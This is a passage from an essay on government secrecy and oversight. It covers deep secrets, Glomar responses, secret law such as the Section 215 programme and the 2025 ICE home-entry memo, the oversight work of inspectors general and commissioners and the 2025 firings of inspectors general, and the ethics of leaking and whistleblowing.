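Whether a secret is deep also depends on how we describe it. During the Second World War, everyone knew that the American government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone imagined an atomic bomb. The bomb was a shallow secret if we describe it as weapons research and a deep one if we describe it as a nuclear weapon. Kant's test had a similar problem, since its result depended on how the maxim was described. Pozen has no general solution, but he suggests asking whether what people already knew gave them fair notice of what officials were doing.

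### Can a deep secret be legitimate?

Second-order publicity, or open debate about what officials may keep secret, depends on outsiders knowing that a secret exists, so it cannot cover a programme that nobody outside has imagined. The usual remedies fail too, because a request under the Freedom of Information Act has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows that officials may have wronged him. Pozen argues that an outsider has to start all such remedies, so they work only on secrets that outsiders already partly know about. They may even encourage officials to make their secrets deeper.

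Pozen thinks that if voters agreed to let officials keep deep secrets, it would be like voting to give up the vote, because they would be consenting to acts they could neither foresee nor check. Officials could say that the public would have agreed if asked, but the only good way to find out is to tell more people, which makes the secret shallower.

Deep secrets are easiest to defend when they are brief. Pozen imagines that the federal agency for disease control discovers an unknown virus in one part of the country and says nothing while it works out how dangerous the virus is. If the virus turns out to be harmless, the agency has prevented a panic. But its doctors are experts on viruses and have no special skill in judging whether people would rather be warned early or spared worry that may prove needless.

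Pozen suggests, as rules of thumb, that a deep secret is less objectionable when officials have clear legal authority, there is a crisis, their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would threaten severe harm, and they disclose the secret as fully and quickly as possible afterwards. The virus case could meet all of these conditions. The atomic bomb meets some of them, since it was wartime and the government announced the bomb on the day it first used one, but its aims were hardly narrow. The wiretapping programme meets few of them. There was a crisis, but the programme conflicted with the 1978 law, ran for years, and was exposed by a newspaper.

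Admitting a secret afterwards matters most for deterrence. An official who knows that a programme will become public in two years has to expect people to judge it, while one who can hide it indefinitely has only a leak to fear. But only the people keeping a deep secret know that an admission is due, so the duty to make one needs some outside support. Pozen suggests laws that require officials to report what kinds of things they do and under what legal authority, without naming targets. More ambitiously, he suggests a register of official documents like Sweden's, which would tell outsiders that a document exists even when they may not read it.

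### Neither confirm nor deny

Sometimes an outsider guesses that a secret exists and asks about it. In 1974 the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine with the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship supposedly built to mine the seabed. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi later asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed, a reply lawyers still call a Glomar response. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that such a reply could be lawful, but required the agency to explain publicly, as fully as it could, why it was necessary.

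To keep secret whom it has files on, a security agency must also refuse to answer people it has no file on. Suppose 1,000 people each ask whether the agency has a file on them, and it has files on 10. If it truthfully tells the other 990 that they have no file and refuses to answer the 10, each refusal reveals that the person has a file. If it refuses everybody, a person who gets a refusal still has only a 1% chance of having a file. If it answers 980 of the 990, the remaining 20 people can each infer a 50% chance.

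Officials can defend this policy openly. A legislature could announce that security agencies will never say whether they are watching a particular person, and most voters would probably understand why. But the policy denies 990 people a harmless answer, and it also hurts anyone whose file officials had no right to open, since that person gets the same refusal as everyone else.

A Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, is no longer justified once the secret is public. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's Glomar response to an American Civil Liberties Union request for records about drone killings, because the president and his advisers had already discussed drone strikes in public. The justification is also much weaker when someone asks about a rule. Refusing to say whether an agency is watching a particular person may protect an investigation,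 but refusing to say whether its officers may watch people without a warrant usually protects the agency only from an argument about the law.

### When the secret is a rule

Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, separates secret law from secret deliberation, secret facts and secret court proceedings, because the arguments for secrecy differ in each case. For example, officials drafting a rule may need privacy to change their minds, but that reason no longer applies once they have adopted the rule.

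*Secret Law* (Manes 2018) counts a memo, manual or legal opinion as law if it lays down general rules that the relevant officials regard as binding on them. Such law is secret if the general public cannot officially get it, even if Congress and the courts can. By this definition, the formal opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel are law, because the rest of the executive branch treats them as binding.

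Manes illustrates the difference with search warrants. Hardly anyone objects when a judge seals a warrant to keep the suspect from hearing of it, but people would object if the government also hid the rules on when police may search. In the previous section's example of the gang's warehouse, the address is a secret fact and Tuesday's raid is a secret operation. A rule that police may raid warehouses without asking a judge would be secret law if the police kept it secret.

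### The arguments against secret law

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a ruler who does not make his rules known fails to make law at all. He thought publication was justified even if only one person in a hundred reads the law, because others copy those who know the rules. Bentham made a similar argument against people who thought the public too ignorant to judge an assembly. Fuller added that publication lets people criticise a rule and notice when officials ignore it. But as Manes points out, even Fuller allowed that "grim necessity" might sometimes require a secret law.

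Donohue goes further and doubts whether a state that hides its law has a legal system. That seems too strong for a state that hides a few rules among thousands. Manes leaves the question aside, since making publicity part of the definition of law assumes the answer. He worries instead about the balance of power. A driver stopped by the police can, at least in principle, find out what the officer may demand and refuse the rest. If the rules are secret, she has to obey the officer or risk refusing a lawful demand. Manes gives the example of the American no-fly list. The government long kept the criteria for listing secret, so a traveller could not argue that he did not meet them.

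The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects to secret law even when it does not affect how people behave. He argues that citizens act together through their laws, so when those laws are secret, citizens do not know what they are doing or what kind of community they belong to. For example, if a secret memo permits torture, a voter who thinks her country forbids it is mistaken.

The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill has found secret law in all three branches of the American government, including classified documents to which Congress gave legal force. He doesn't think abolishing secret law is realistic, so he would allow it under conditions. Public law should prevail over it, it should never create crimes, and it should expire unless officials renew it. Officials should also announce that they have made a secret law, which would turn it into a shallow secret.

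### Rules that work only unseen

In *Logically Private Laws*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2019) defends some secret laws on the grounds that they would lose their value if people knew of them. Criminals and enemies would find ways round them, and the people they benefit would misguidedly vote them away. He thinks such laws can still be democratic if elected representatives make and oversee them.

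The worry about evasion is reasonable, but it usually justifies less secrecy than MacIntosh wants. A tax authority might secretly tell its inspectors to ignore discrepancies under 100, because everybody would cheat by 99 if the rule were public. It could instead publish the fact that a threshold exists and hide only the number. Manes would find such a rule fairly harmless anyway. He judges secret laws by how much they affect people outside government, how surprising they are, how much detail officials disclose, how long the secrecy lasts and how deep it is.

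MacIntosh's other reason is much harder to accept, because it treats the public's disapproval of a policy as grounds for not telling them about it. Officials who believe in a policy will nearly always think that its opponents have misunderstood it. One of his own examples also counts against him. He reports that Canadian party leaders have long had a quiet pact to keep the death penalty from coming back, because a horrible crime might inflame voters into demanding it. But Canada abolished the death penalty by public law, and in 1987 its House of Commons openly debated restoring it and voted against doing so, by 148 to 127.

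### The secret meaning of Section 215

A government can publish all its statutes and still have secret law. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order requiring a business to hand over "any tangible things", such as books, records and documents. The court, which Congress created in 1978, sits in secret and at that time normally heard only from the government. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation" into terrorism or spying.

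An ordinary reader would picture an agent asking for one suspect's hotel bills. In May 2006 the government asked the court for something else, and the court agreed. Its orders made telephone companies hand over records of practically all their customers' calls, day after day, showing which numbers called each other, when and for how long, though not what anyone said. The records went to the NSA, which the section did not mention. The argument ran roughly like this:

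1. The FBI is investigating terrorist groups.
2. Some members of those groups, whom nobody has identified yet, use American telephones.
3. The NSA can find them only by tracing contacts through a complete set of records.
4. So the complete set is relevant to the investigation.

The reasoning in the last step makes everyone's bank statements relevant too, so the word "relevant" no longer limits anything. Manes calls the court's interpretations novel and aggressive.

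Citizens could read Section 215 in full and still not know what it allowed. Official statistics misled them further. The Justice Department reported 212 applications for Section 215 orders in 2012, which sounds like a few hundred suspects, but a handful of orders covered millions of people.

Most legislators knew little more. The intelligence committees received briefings, and before Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, the executive branch wrote short classified accounts of the programme for other members to read in a secure room. The House intelligence committee did not pass the 2011 account on to other representatives, though its chairman later said members could have attended briefings. Many representatives who had joined Congress that January therefore voted on the law without having seen how the government interpreted it. Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, could say in debate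 only that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". His warning made the secret shallower because people now knew a hidden interpretation existed, but they still couldn't debate it.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, from documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised it. The government argued that Congress had approved its secret interpretation of the section by renewing it, but the judges replied that Congress could not have approved a programme that many members and the public knew nothing about. A month later Congress ended the bulk collection and required the government to publish the surveillance court's important rulings as far as was safe. Congress debated the new rules openly but kept the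 names of suspects secret.

### Secret rules in 2025 and 2026

Pozen doubts that secret laws can be very deep, because the people who enforce them have to know about them. American immigration officials tested this claim in 2025.

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, police normally need a judge's warrant to enter a home without consent. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a "warrant of removal", Form I-205, which an immigration official signs after someone has received a final deportation order. ICE had long told its officers that this form did not allow them to enter a home. On 12 May 2025 its acting director, Todd Lyons, signed a memo telling them that it did. Officers had to knock, identify themselves and wait a reasonable time, and could then use "a necessary and reasonable amount of force" to get in. Lyons wrote that lawyers at the Department of Homeland Security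 had recently decided that the constitution did not prohibit this.

Lyons addressed the memo to all ICE personnel, but most of them never received a copy. Whistleblower Aid's *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), which lawyers sent to Congress on 7 January on behalf of two unnamed officials, describes how supervisors briefed their staff aloud. One of the officials read the memo in front of a supervisor for a few minutes, could not take notes and had to hand it back. The supervisor mentioned that another employee had lost his post after contradicting a superior. Both officials also understood that instructors were to teach recruits the new rule by word of mouth, although the written course material still stated the opposite.

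The Associated Press' *Immigration officers assert sweeping power to enter homes without a judge's warrant* (2026) made the memo public two weeks later. A congressional official had given the AP the memo and the complaint, and its reporters verified the complaint's accounts. CBS News' *Internal memo authorizes ICE to enter homes without judicial warrants* called the memo a sweeping reversal of longstanding rules. On the same day Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the department about its "secret policy". The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone* cites an NBC News report that officers had been forcing their way into homes on this basis since the summer of 2025. It also lists a lawsuit that two Boston community groups filed on 30 January.

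So the rule stayed hidden for eight months, and officers used it for much of that time. On 11 January 2026, officers in tactical gear broke into the Minneapolis home of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian with a deportation order, with their rifles drawn. In a letter to the department, Raskin (2026) and other House Democrats blamed the memo for such entries and noted that Gibson had won his release on constitutional grounds.

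The people inside these homes could see the officers but could not look up the rule the officers were following. Lawyers and charities had told them, correctly as far as anyone outside the government knew, that they could keep the door shut unless the officers had a judge's warrant. Whistleblower Aid warned that the conflict between this advice and the secret rule could lead to violence at the door.

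MacIntosh's worry about evasion is a weak justification for the department's secrecy. Lyons did not let officers force their way into other people's homes on the form alone, so someone who knew the rule could evade it by staying with a friend. But the department could have published the rule and kept each planned arrest secret. Once the memo was out, the department publicly defended the policy by arguing that everyone affected had already had due process and a final order, an argument it could have made in May.

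The Justice Department's legal opinions are harder to see, because fewer people need to know them. When the US military was killing people in autumn 2025 on boats that the government said were carrying drugs, the government relied on a classified opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel that the strikes were lawful. Reporters learned that the opinion existed, and members of Congress could read it that November, but the public could not. The Obama administration did much the same in 2011, when it killed an American citizen in Yemen under legal standards it would not publish. In 2014 a court ordered the government to release much of the reasoning because officials had already described it in speeches, so the government would have had a better claim to secrecy if they had said nothing.

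## Overseers who see secrets for the public

Letting members of Congress read the classified opinion on the boat strikes was an example of proxy publicity, in which a few trusted people see secret material and judge it on behalf of a public that is not allowed to see it. Democracies with intelligence services rely on this practice.

Proxy publicity has one advantage over the ordinary kind. Most people never read what governments disclose, whereas a proxy is paid to read it. But a handful of people now have to do the work of the whole public, and to do it they need:

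1. Access that they can compel. An overseer who sees only what an agency volunteers is unlikely to see the abuse.
2. Competence to understand what they see, which for surveillance means lawyers and engineers.
3. Independence from the people they watch, so that they judge roughly as the public would.
4. Freedom to speak, at least enough to say that something is wrong.
5. Power to impose a cost, or a line to somebody who has it.

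These needs follow the order of the five-step argument, and lacking one can waste the rest.

### Four kinds of proxy

The US Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after a Senate inquiry exposed decades of spying on lawful political activity. The committees can push Congress to cut an agency's funding or change its powers, but their members may not understand what they are overseeing. In July 2003 the White House briefed a few congressional leaders on the NSA's wiretapping without court orders. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand that he was neither a technician nor an attorney and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope as a record, and the programme continued.

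Inspectors general work inside the agencies they watch. Congress created them by law in 1978 to conduct independent audits and investigations (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman 2026, *Independent and Effective Inspectors General*). There are now more than 70, according to CBPP (2025), a Washington research institute, and the president appoints 36 with the Senate's consent. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, reported on national security letters, with which the FBI can demand phone and bank records without asking a judge. The FBI had made about 143,000 such requests in three years and reported 26 possible violations. Fine's staff checked 77 investigative files, and 17 of them contained possible violations that the FBI had missed.

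Independent commissioners oversee agencies from outside. Since 2017, Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has overseen surveillance by police and intelligence agencies. For the most intrusive methods, a minister's warrant normally takes effect only if the commissioner or a fellow judge approves it. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner, Adrian Fulford, that it had been storing intercepted material without proper limits on copying or keeping it. Senior MI5 staff had known about the risk for roughly three years, while judges kept approving warrants on the assurance that the rules were being followed. Fulford called the handling of the data undoubtedly unlawful. The public found out because the campaign group Liberty was already suing the government.

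Journalists also act as proxies for the public when they learn a secret and negotiate with officials over what to print. In autumn 2004 two *New York Times* reporters had the story of the wiretapping programme that Rockefeller could not discuss. Officials told their editors that printing it would help terrorists, and that government lawyers were satisfied the programme was legal. The paper held the story for about a year, during which George W. Bush won re-election, and then published it without some technical details. Its editors had no good way to check either claim. The second turned out to be misleading, because senior Justice Department lawyers had nearly resigned over the programme.

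Here are rough scores, with inspectors general as they stood before 2025:

| | Intelligence committees | Inspectors general | Independent commissioners | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good on paper, but agencies shape the briefings | Good | Good | None they can compel |
| Competence | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Independence | Mixed, because of party loyalty | Fair, though the president can dismiss many of them | Good in Britain, weaker in the US | Good |
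| Freedom to speak | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Power to impose a cost | Good | Poor, since they can only recommend or refer | Good where they approve warrants | Only through readers |

People with more access to government secrets tend to be less free to speak about them. Governments show secrets to overseers on condition that they keep quiet. Journalists have made no such promise, so they can publish what they learn but cannot demand to see anything.

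### Did the overseer look?

When the public cannot see a secret, it also cannot check whether the overseer who sees it on the public's behalf did the work. If the commissioner reports that all is well at MI5, the public cannot tell whether he is right, or whether his inspectors missed something or did not inspect at all.

A clean report should give little comfort when the public can't tell whether the overseer is diligent. In an invented example, 100 of 200 agencies are breaking the law. Half of each group have a diligent overseer, who catches 80% of lawbreakers, and half have a lazy one, who catches none. No overseer makes false accusations. The diligent overseers catch 40 lawbreakers, so the other 60 get clean reports, along with the 100 innocent agencies. That means 60 of the 160 clean reports, or 38%, are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the public's suspicion of an agency only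 from 50% to 38%. If everyone knew that all the overseers were diligent, suspicion would fall to 17%.

The critical reports are all correct, so an overseer's criticism is much easier to believe than its reassurance. An overseer that has criticised before is also more believable when it later finds nothing. Overseers have to earn trust, as officials do in Bruno's reading of Bentham.

Governments have tried several ways of letting outsiders check the checker.

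One safeguard is to have more than one overseer. Rival overseers can expose each other's failures, and if they inspect the same files independently, they can tell the public roughly how many errors they both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team caught 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all errors, its 30 imply a total of about 100. The two teams together found 58, so they missed about 42. Both could publish these figures without revealing a single case. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for anybody to find, as deliberate abuses usually are.

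Publishing error counts takes less work, and Britain's commissioner does it every year. But a low count on its own, like a clean page in Bentham's complaint book, can mean either that little went wrong or that errors went unrecorded. The FBI's 26 reported violations looked few beside 143,000 requests until Fine's staff checked files and found more. A count is therefore much more useful when someone outside the agency checks a sample.

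Dissents also help by showing outsiders where people who have read the same secrets disagree. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a small American agency that reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. In January 2014 it reported on the bulk collection of telephone records under Section 215. Three members concluded that the section did not authorise the programme, and two disagreed and published their reasons. All five had access to the classified record, so readers without access could still compare the two legal arguments. The board also reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. However, the report came seven months after Snowden's disclosures, and the board had only recently acquired a full-time chair.

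Adversarial advocates can challenge the government within a secret proceeding. Since 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances when a case raises a significant new question. In 2018 such lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for Americans were too loose. The judge largely agreed, an appeals court upheld part of his ruling, and the FBI had to tighten its procedures. But a judge can decide that an advocate is not needed, and the advocate has no client who could tell her the government has its facts wrong.

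All of these measures make it more likely that someone has looked at the secrets, but the public must still trust a person. The cryptographic methods discussed later try to remove that need.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, by the count in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

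The law let the president dismiss inspectors general only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons specific to each case. Law&Crime reports that Congress added the second requirement because Trump had given no reason in his first term beyond a loss of confidence. This time he gave neither notice nor case-specific reasons. Eight of the fired officials sued. Another former inspector general, Eric Soskin of the Department of Transportation, filed a brief supporting the government.

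In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes held that it was "obvious" the president had broken the law by firing inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider losing 30 days of work the kind of irreparable harm that justifies such an order. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress a letter and fired them again a month later. She put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about a fired member of the Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment. The claims still open include one for back pay.

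On 21 January 2025 the White House asked the privacy board's Democratic members to resign within two days and fired them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). That left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams. The Record reports that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue those it had already approved.

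Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. About six weeks later, on 1 July, the D.C. Circuit suspended the order reinstating them (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that Congress must be explicit when it restricts the president's power of removal, and the board's statute contains no explicit restriction. The appeal then waited for *Slaughter* as well (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

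The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that it upheld the firing by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the ruling probably reaches other commissions that wield executive power by suing, making binding rules or deciding claims. The privacy board can only investigate, advise and report, which may be its best argument that the ruling does not cover it.

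LeBlanc and Felten still have to show that Congress meant to protect them from being fired. At the appeals court hearing on 17 November 2026, their lawyer relied on the statute's history, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted the law's clause saying that members serve at the president's pleasure.

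### What the remaining overseers do

Inspectors general in the cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Their staffs had shrunk by more than 19% on average since December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*.

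These figures don't prove that anyone is afraid, because staff cuts and a government shutdown of several weeks in that period could also have reduced the number of reports. In The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026), several offices blamed the shutdown and staff cuts for missing their legal deadlines. But a president who wants less oversight can get it just as well by cutting staff as by frightening them.

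There is some evidence of fear among the Justice Department's watchdogs. Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* examined the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office received 1,666 complaints, the most in two decades, and opened seven investigations, the fewest in that period. It had opened an average of more than 18 a year over the previous decade. The administration had fired its director, and it had lost 13 of its 29 staff. A former official told Reuters that the department's watchdogs were "afraid of doing any watching". Spokespeople for the department and its inspector general denied that either office was avoiding difficult cases.

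Some overseers still speak publicly. Although the Education Department withheld documents and interviews from its inspector general's staff, they published a report saying that the administration's job cuts appeared to have hit offices with legal duties, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Some Education Department cuts ‘appear’ to impact legal duties, OIG says*. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* concludes that Trump has brought the inspectors general largely, but not entirely, under his control, and that Congress bears much of the blame.

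New appointments may matter more than the firings in the long run. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before Trump made her the inspector general who oversees him. She now also leads the council of inspectors general, which the Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group* calls a watchdog of the watchdogs because it organises their reviews of each other. Overseers who check each other are a much weaker safeguard when the same person picks them all. A press article on the website of Democratic Rep. Jared Huffman's office says that some of the new appointees have singled out the president's political opponents. Such an overseer is worse than a vacancy, because the trust that earlier inspectors general earned can make an official's grudges seem credible.

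### Overseers whom the watched can remove

A respectable argument for letting a president fire overseers is that an inspector whom nobody can remove answers to nobody, like the head keeper of Bentham's prison without its visitors, while voters did at least choose the president. This argument supports giving somebody the power of removal, but that need not be the person under inspection. In Britain, apart from a few cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence, the prime minister cannot remove the Investigatory Powers Commissioner during a three-year term unless both Houses of Parliament agree. The prime minister does have a say in reappointment, so this protection is incomplete.

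Congress relied on publicity to protect American inspectors general. The president could fire them but had to announce it beforehand and explain why, presumably because Congress expected a bad explanation to embarrass him. This applied the five-step argument to the overseers themselves, and it failed at the fourth step. The dismissals were on the front pages within a day. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the missing reasons. A judge ruled that the president had broken the law but had no suitable penalty to impose. The Senate could have refused to confirm any replacements until it got the reasons, but it confirmed Mason that summer.

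Reuters reported that a Justice Department whistleblower took allegations against senior Trump officials to the inspector general, whose office referred the whistleblower to the Office of Professional Responsibility. Reuters could not establish whether anyone there pursued the matter. An official in that position may well go to a newspaper instead next time.

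## Leaks and whistleblowing

An official who gives a secret to a newspaper bypasses both the managers who chose to hide it and the overseers who were supposed to see it. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, defines a leak roughly as a disclosure of confidential information to a journalist, outside any formal process, by a government insider who expects to stay anonymous. Journalists call the disclosure a plant if the insider's superiors approved it. Whistleblowers aim to expose wrongdoing, and may report it inside the organisation, to an outside authority or to the public. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), going public raises the most ethical questions.

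| | Who receives it | Did superiors approve? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | A journalist | Yes | Unnamed officials describe American drone strikes in Yemen, probably with the White House's blessing |
| Ordinary leak | A journalist | No | An official reveals a rival agency's plan in order to sink it |
| Internal whistleblowing | A superior, an investigator or a legislator | No, but the law allows it | Sergeant Joseph Darby reports the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, to army investigators |
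| Public whistleblowing | The public, usually through a journalist | No | Edward Snowden gives NSA documents to reporters |

A disclosure can start as whistleblowing and become a leak. The complaint about the secret rule on entering immigrants' homes, for example, went lawfully to Congress, and an official there passed it to the Associated Press.

### Why a wrongful secret may need an insider

Officials decide what to classify, what to release and much of what their overseers see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* points out that American officials can classify even records of unlawful conduct, and that the rules give no weight to the value of an informed public debate. Outsiders cannot request documents they do not suspect exist. Overseers may not help either. Bellaby (2018) argues in *The ethics of whistleblowing* that swearing them to secrecy only adds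 another layer of people whom nobody observes. When the people who control lawful disclosure want to hide an abuse, it comes out only if an insider reveals it. Insiders also understand their agency's work in more detail than voters and legislators can, according to Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019).

The Tuskegee study fits this argument well. From 1932, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and went on withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, filed two official protests. When these failed, he gave the story to the press, and the government ended the study in 1972. Delmas (2015) notes in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that Buxtun did not face legal action for going public.

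That is a reason to want some leaks. It doesn't tell us whether the people who leak will choose the right secrets.

### Sagar's dilemma

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that democracies face a dilemma. Legislators and judges cannot reliably expose wrongdoing, he says, because they depend on the executive for information and tend to defer to it. Leakers can expose it, but they are accountable to nobody. They choose what to reveal and what to leave out, and rivals may respond with leaks of their own, so the public "can never be entirely certain as to which disclosures are reliable".

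Sagar would keep leaking illegal, because no single official can know which disclosures will serve the public. But he thinks an official may sometimes be morally right to break the law. Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, lists his conditions:

1. The leak reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. It rests on clear and convincing evidence.
3. It does not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety.
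4. It is as limited in scope and scale as possible.
5. The leaker makes it openly.

When a leak reveals gross wrongdoing, Sagar waives the condition that officials give their names, since fewer well-meaning officials would come forward if they had to.

Aftergood, who campaigns against excessive secrecy, thinks Snowden met most of these conditions. Many people regarded the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records as an abuse, official documents proved it, and Snowden gave his name. Officials dispute whether he endangered the public. The fourth condition is the hardest for him to meet, because he disclosed much more than the telephone programme. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010, meets it less well.

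Aftergood is most troubled that Snowden fled. He cites a federal judge, T. S. Ellis, who thought a leaker should be willing to say, "I did it. Give me the consequences". This argument would be more persuasive if the leaker could defend himself properly at trial. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, the main American law against leaks, the jury does not weigh the public benefit of a disclosure. According to Pozen, no court has ever accepted the defence that officials should not have classified the information.

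Sagar's third condition requires a leaker to estimate the danger to the public, which is awkward for his argument that leaks should stay illegal because officials cannot reliably make that sort of judgement. In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) objects that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do and sets conditions that are too restrictive.

Aftergood challenges the other half of the dilemma by arguing that lawful oversight works better than Sagar allows. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch overturned agencies' classification decisions fully in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%. That is impressive for officials reviewing other officials, but the panel hears appeals only about documents that somebody already knows to ask for, so its record is weak evidence of how well oversight handles deep secrets.

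### Vigilantes with good reasons

The philosopher Candice Delmas concedes that leaking classified information is a kind of vigilantism. In a democracy, people entrust decisions about state secrets to the government, and a leaker makes one of those decisions herself to challenge how officials use their power. Delmas thinks this is wrong unless the leaker has a special justification.

Delmas finds the other usual objections less convincing. Officials promise to keep secrets, but a promise binds less when keeping it means hiding a serious wrong, just as a gangster's promise to keep quiet about a murder does not bind him. Some call leakers disloyal, but a person can break the law out of concern for her country. Officials also complain that leaks damage trust in government, and Delmas agrees, but she replies that trust is worth having only if the government deserves it.

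In her view, three conditions can justify a leak. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker must try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and must take serious precautions to limit the harm.

Delmas and Sagar disagree most about leaking secrets that do not conceal abuses. If an official had leaked the classified legal opinion on the American boat strikes of 2025, Sagar would ask whether the opinion revealed an abuse of authority, which lawyers could dispute for years. For Delmas, the public's need to debate when its government may kill people would be enough to justify the leak.

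Her condition is easier to apply but also easier to abuse, because almost any official who loses an argument can persuade herself that the public ought to hear it. One way to limit abuse is to ask whether the public has had a say in the secrecy. If a legislature has openly decided that police may hide the identities of undercover officers, a leaker who names one overrides a decision that voters could have contested. If nobody outside knew that a programme existed, there was no such decision to override, so leaks of these deep secrets are easier to justify.

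Many defenders of whistleblowers say that whistleblowers have a right to speak. Boot, in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, denies that individuals have any such legal or moral right and proposes a justification defence instead. A defendant who uses this defence admits that she did what the law forbids but argues that she had good enough reasons in that case. This seems the better approach, since a court could then acquit one leaker without letting every official publish files. It would also remove one excuse leakers have for fleeing prosecution.

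### Why leaders put up with leaks

Presidents regularly denounce leaks, and American law makes nearly every deliberate leak of classified information a crime. Yet from 1917 to 2013 the government brought only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press, eight of them under President Obama. Pozen reports that even among the leaks officials had documented, fewer than 3 in 1,000 led to an indictment.

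The usual explanation for why so few leakers are prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and that trials would reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks this leaves too much unexplained. Agencies outside the intelligence services hardly ever reported leaks to the Justice Department, and they seldom disciplined their own leakers, which would not have required a trial. The department limited its own power to demand journalists' records. In 2000 President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made any knowing disclosure of classified information a crime.

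Pozen argues that leaders tolerate leaks partly because they gain from them. For example, if the White House wants Americans to know that Yemen's government agreed to drone strikes, but does not want to embarrass that government by announcing it, an unnamed official can tell a reporter. The CIA can still refuse to confirm or deny that it has records on the subject, because courts hold that only official disclosures end that privilege.

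Planting stories works only while readers cannot tell plants from leaks. As Pozen puts it, "Plants need to be watered with leaks." Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 100 stories from unnamed officials in a year, 40 of them planted and 60 leaked. If nobody prosecutes, any one story has a 40% chance of being a plant. If prosecutors charge the leakers behind 54 of the 60, plants make up 40 of the remaining 46 stories, or 87%, and readers will treat stories whose sources go unpunished as propaganda.

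He adds that many disclosures fall between plants and leaks, and he calls these "pleaks". For example, a secretary of state may talk to a reporter without asking the president, but with a good idea of what he will tolerate. Prosecutors who investigated such stories thoroughly would repeatedly trace them to powerful people.

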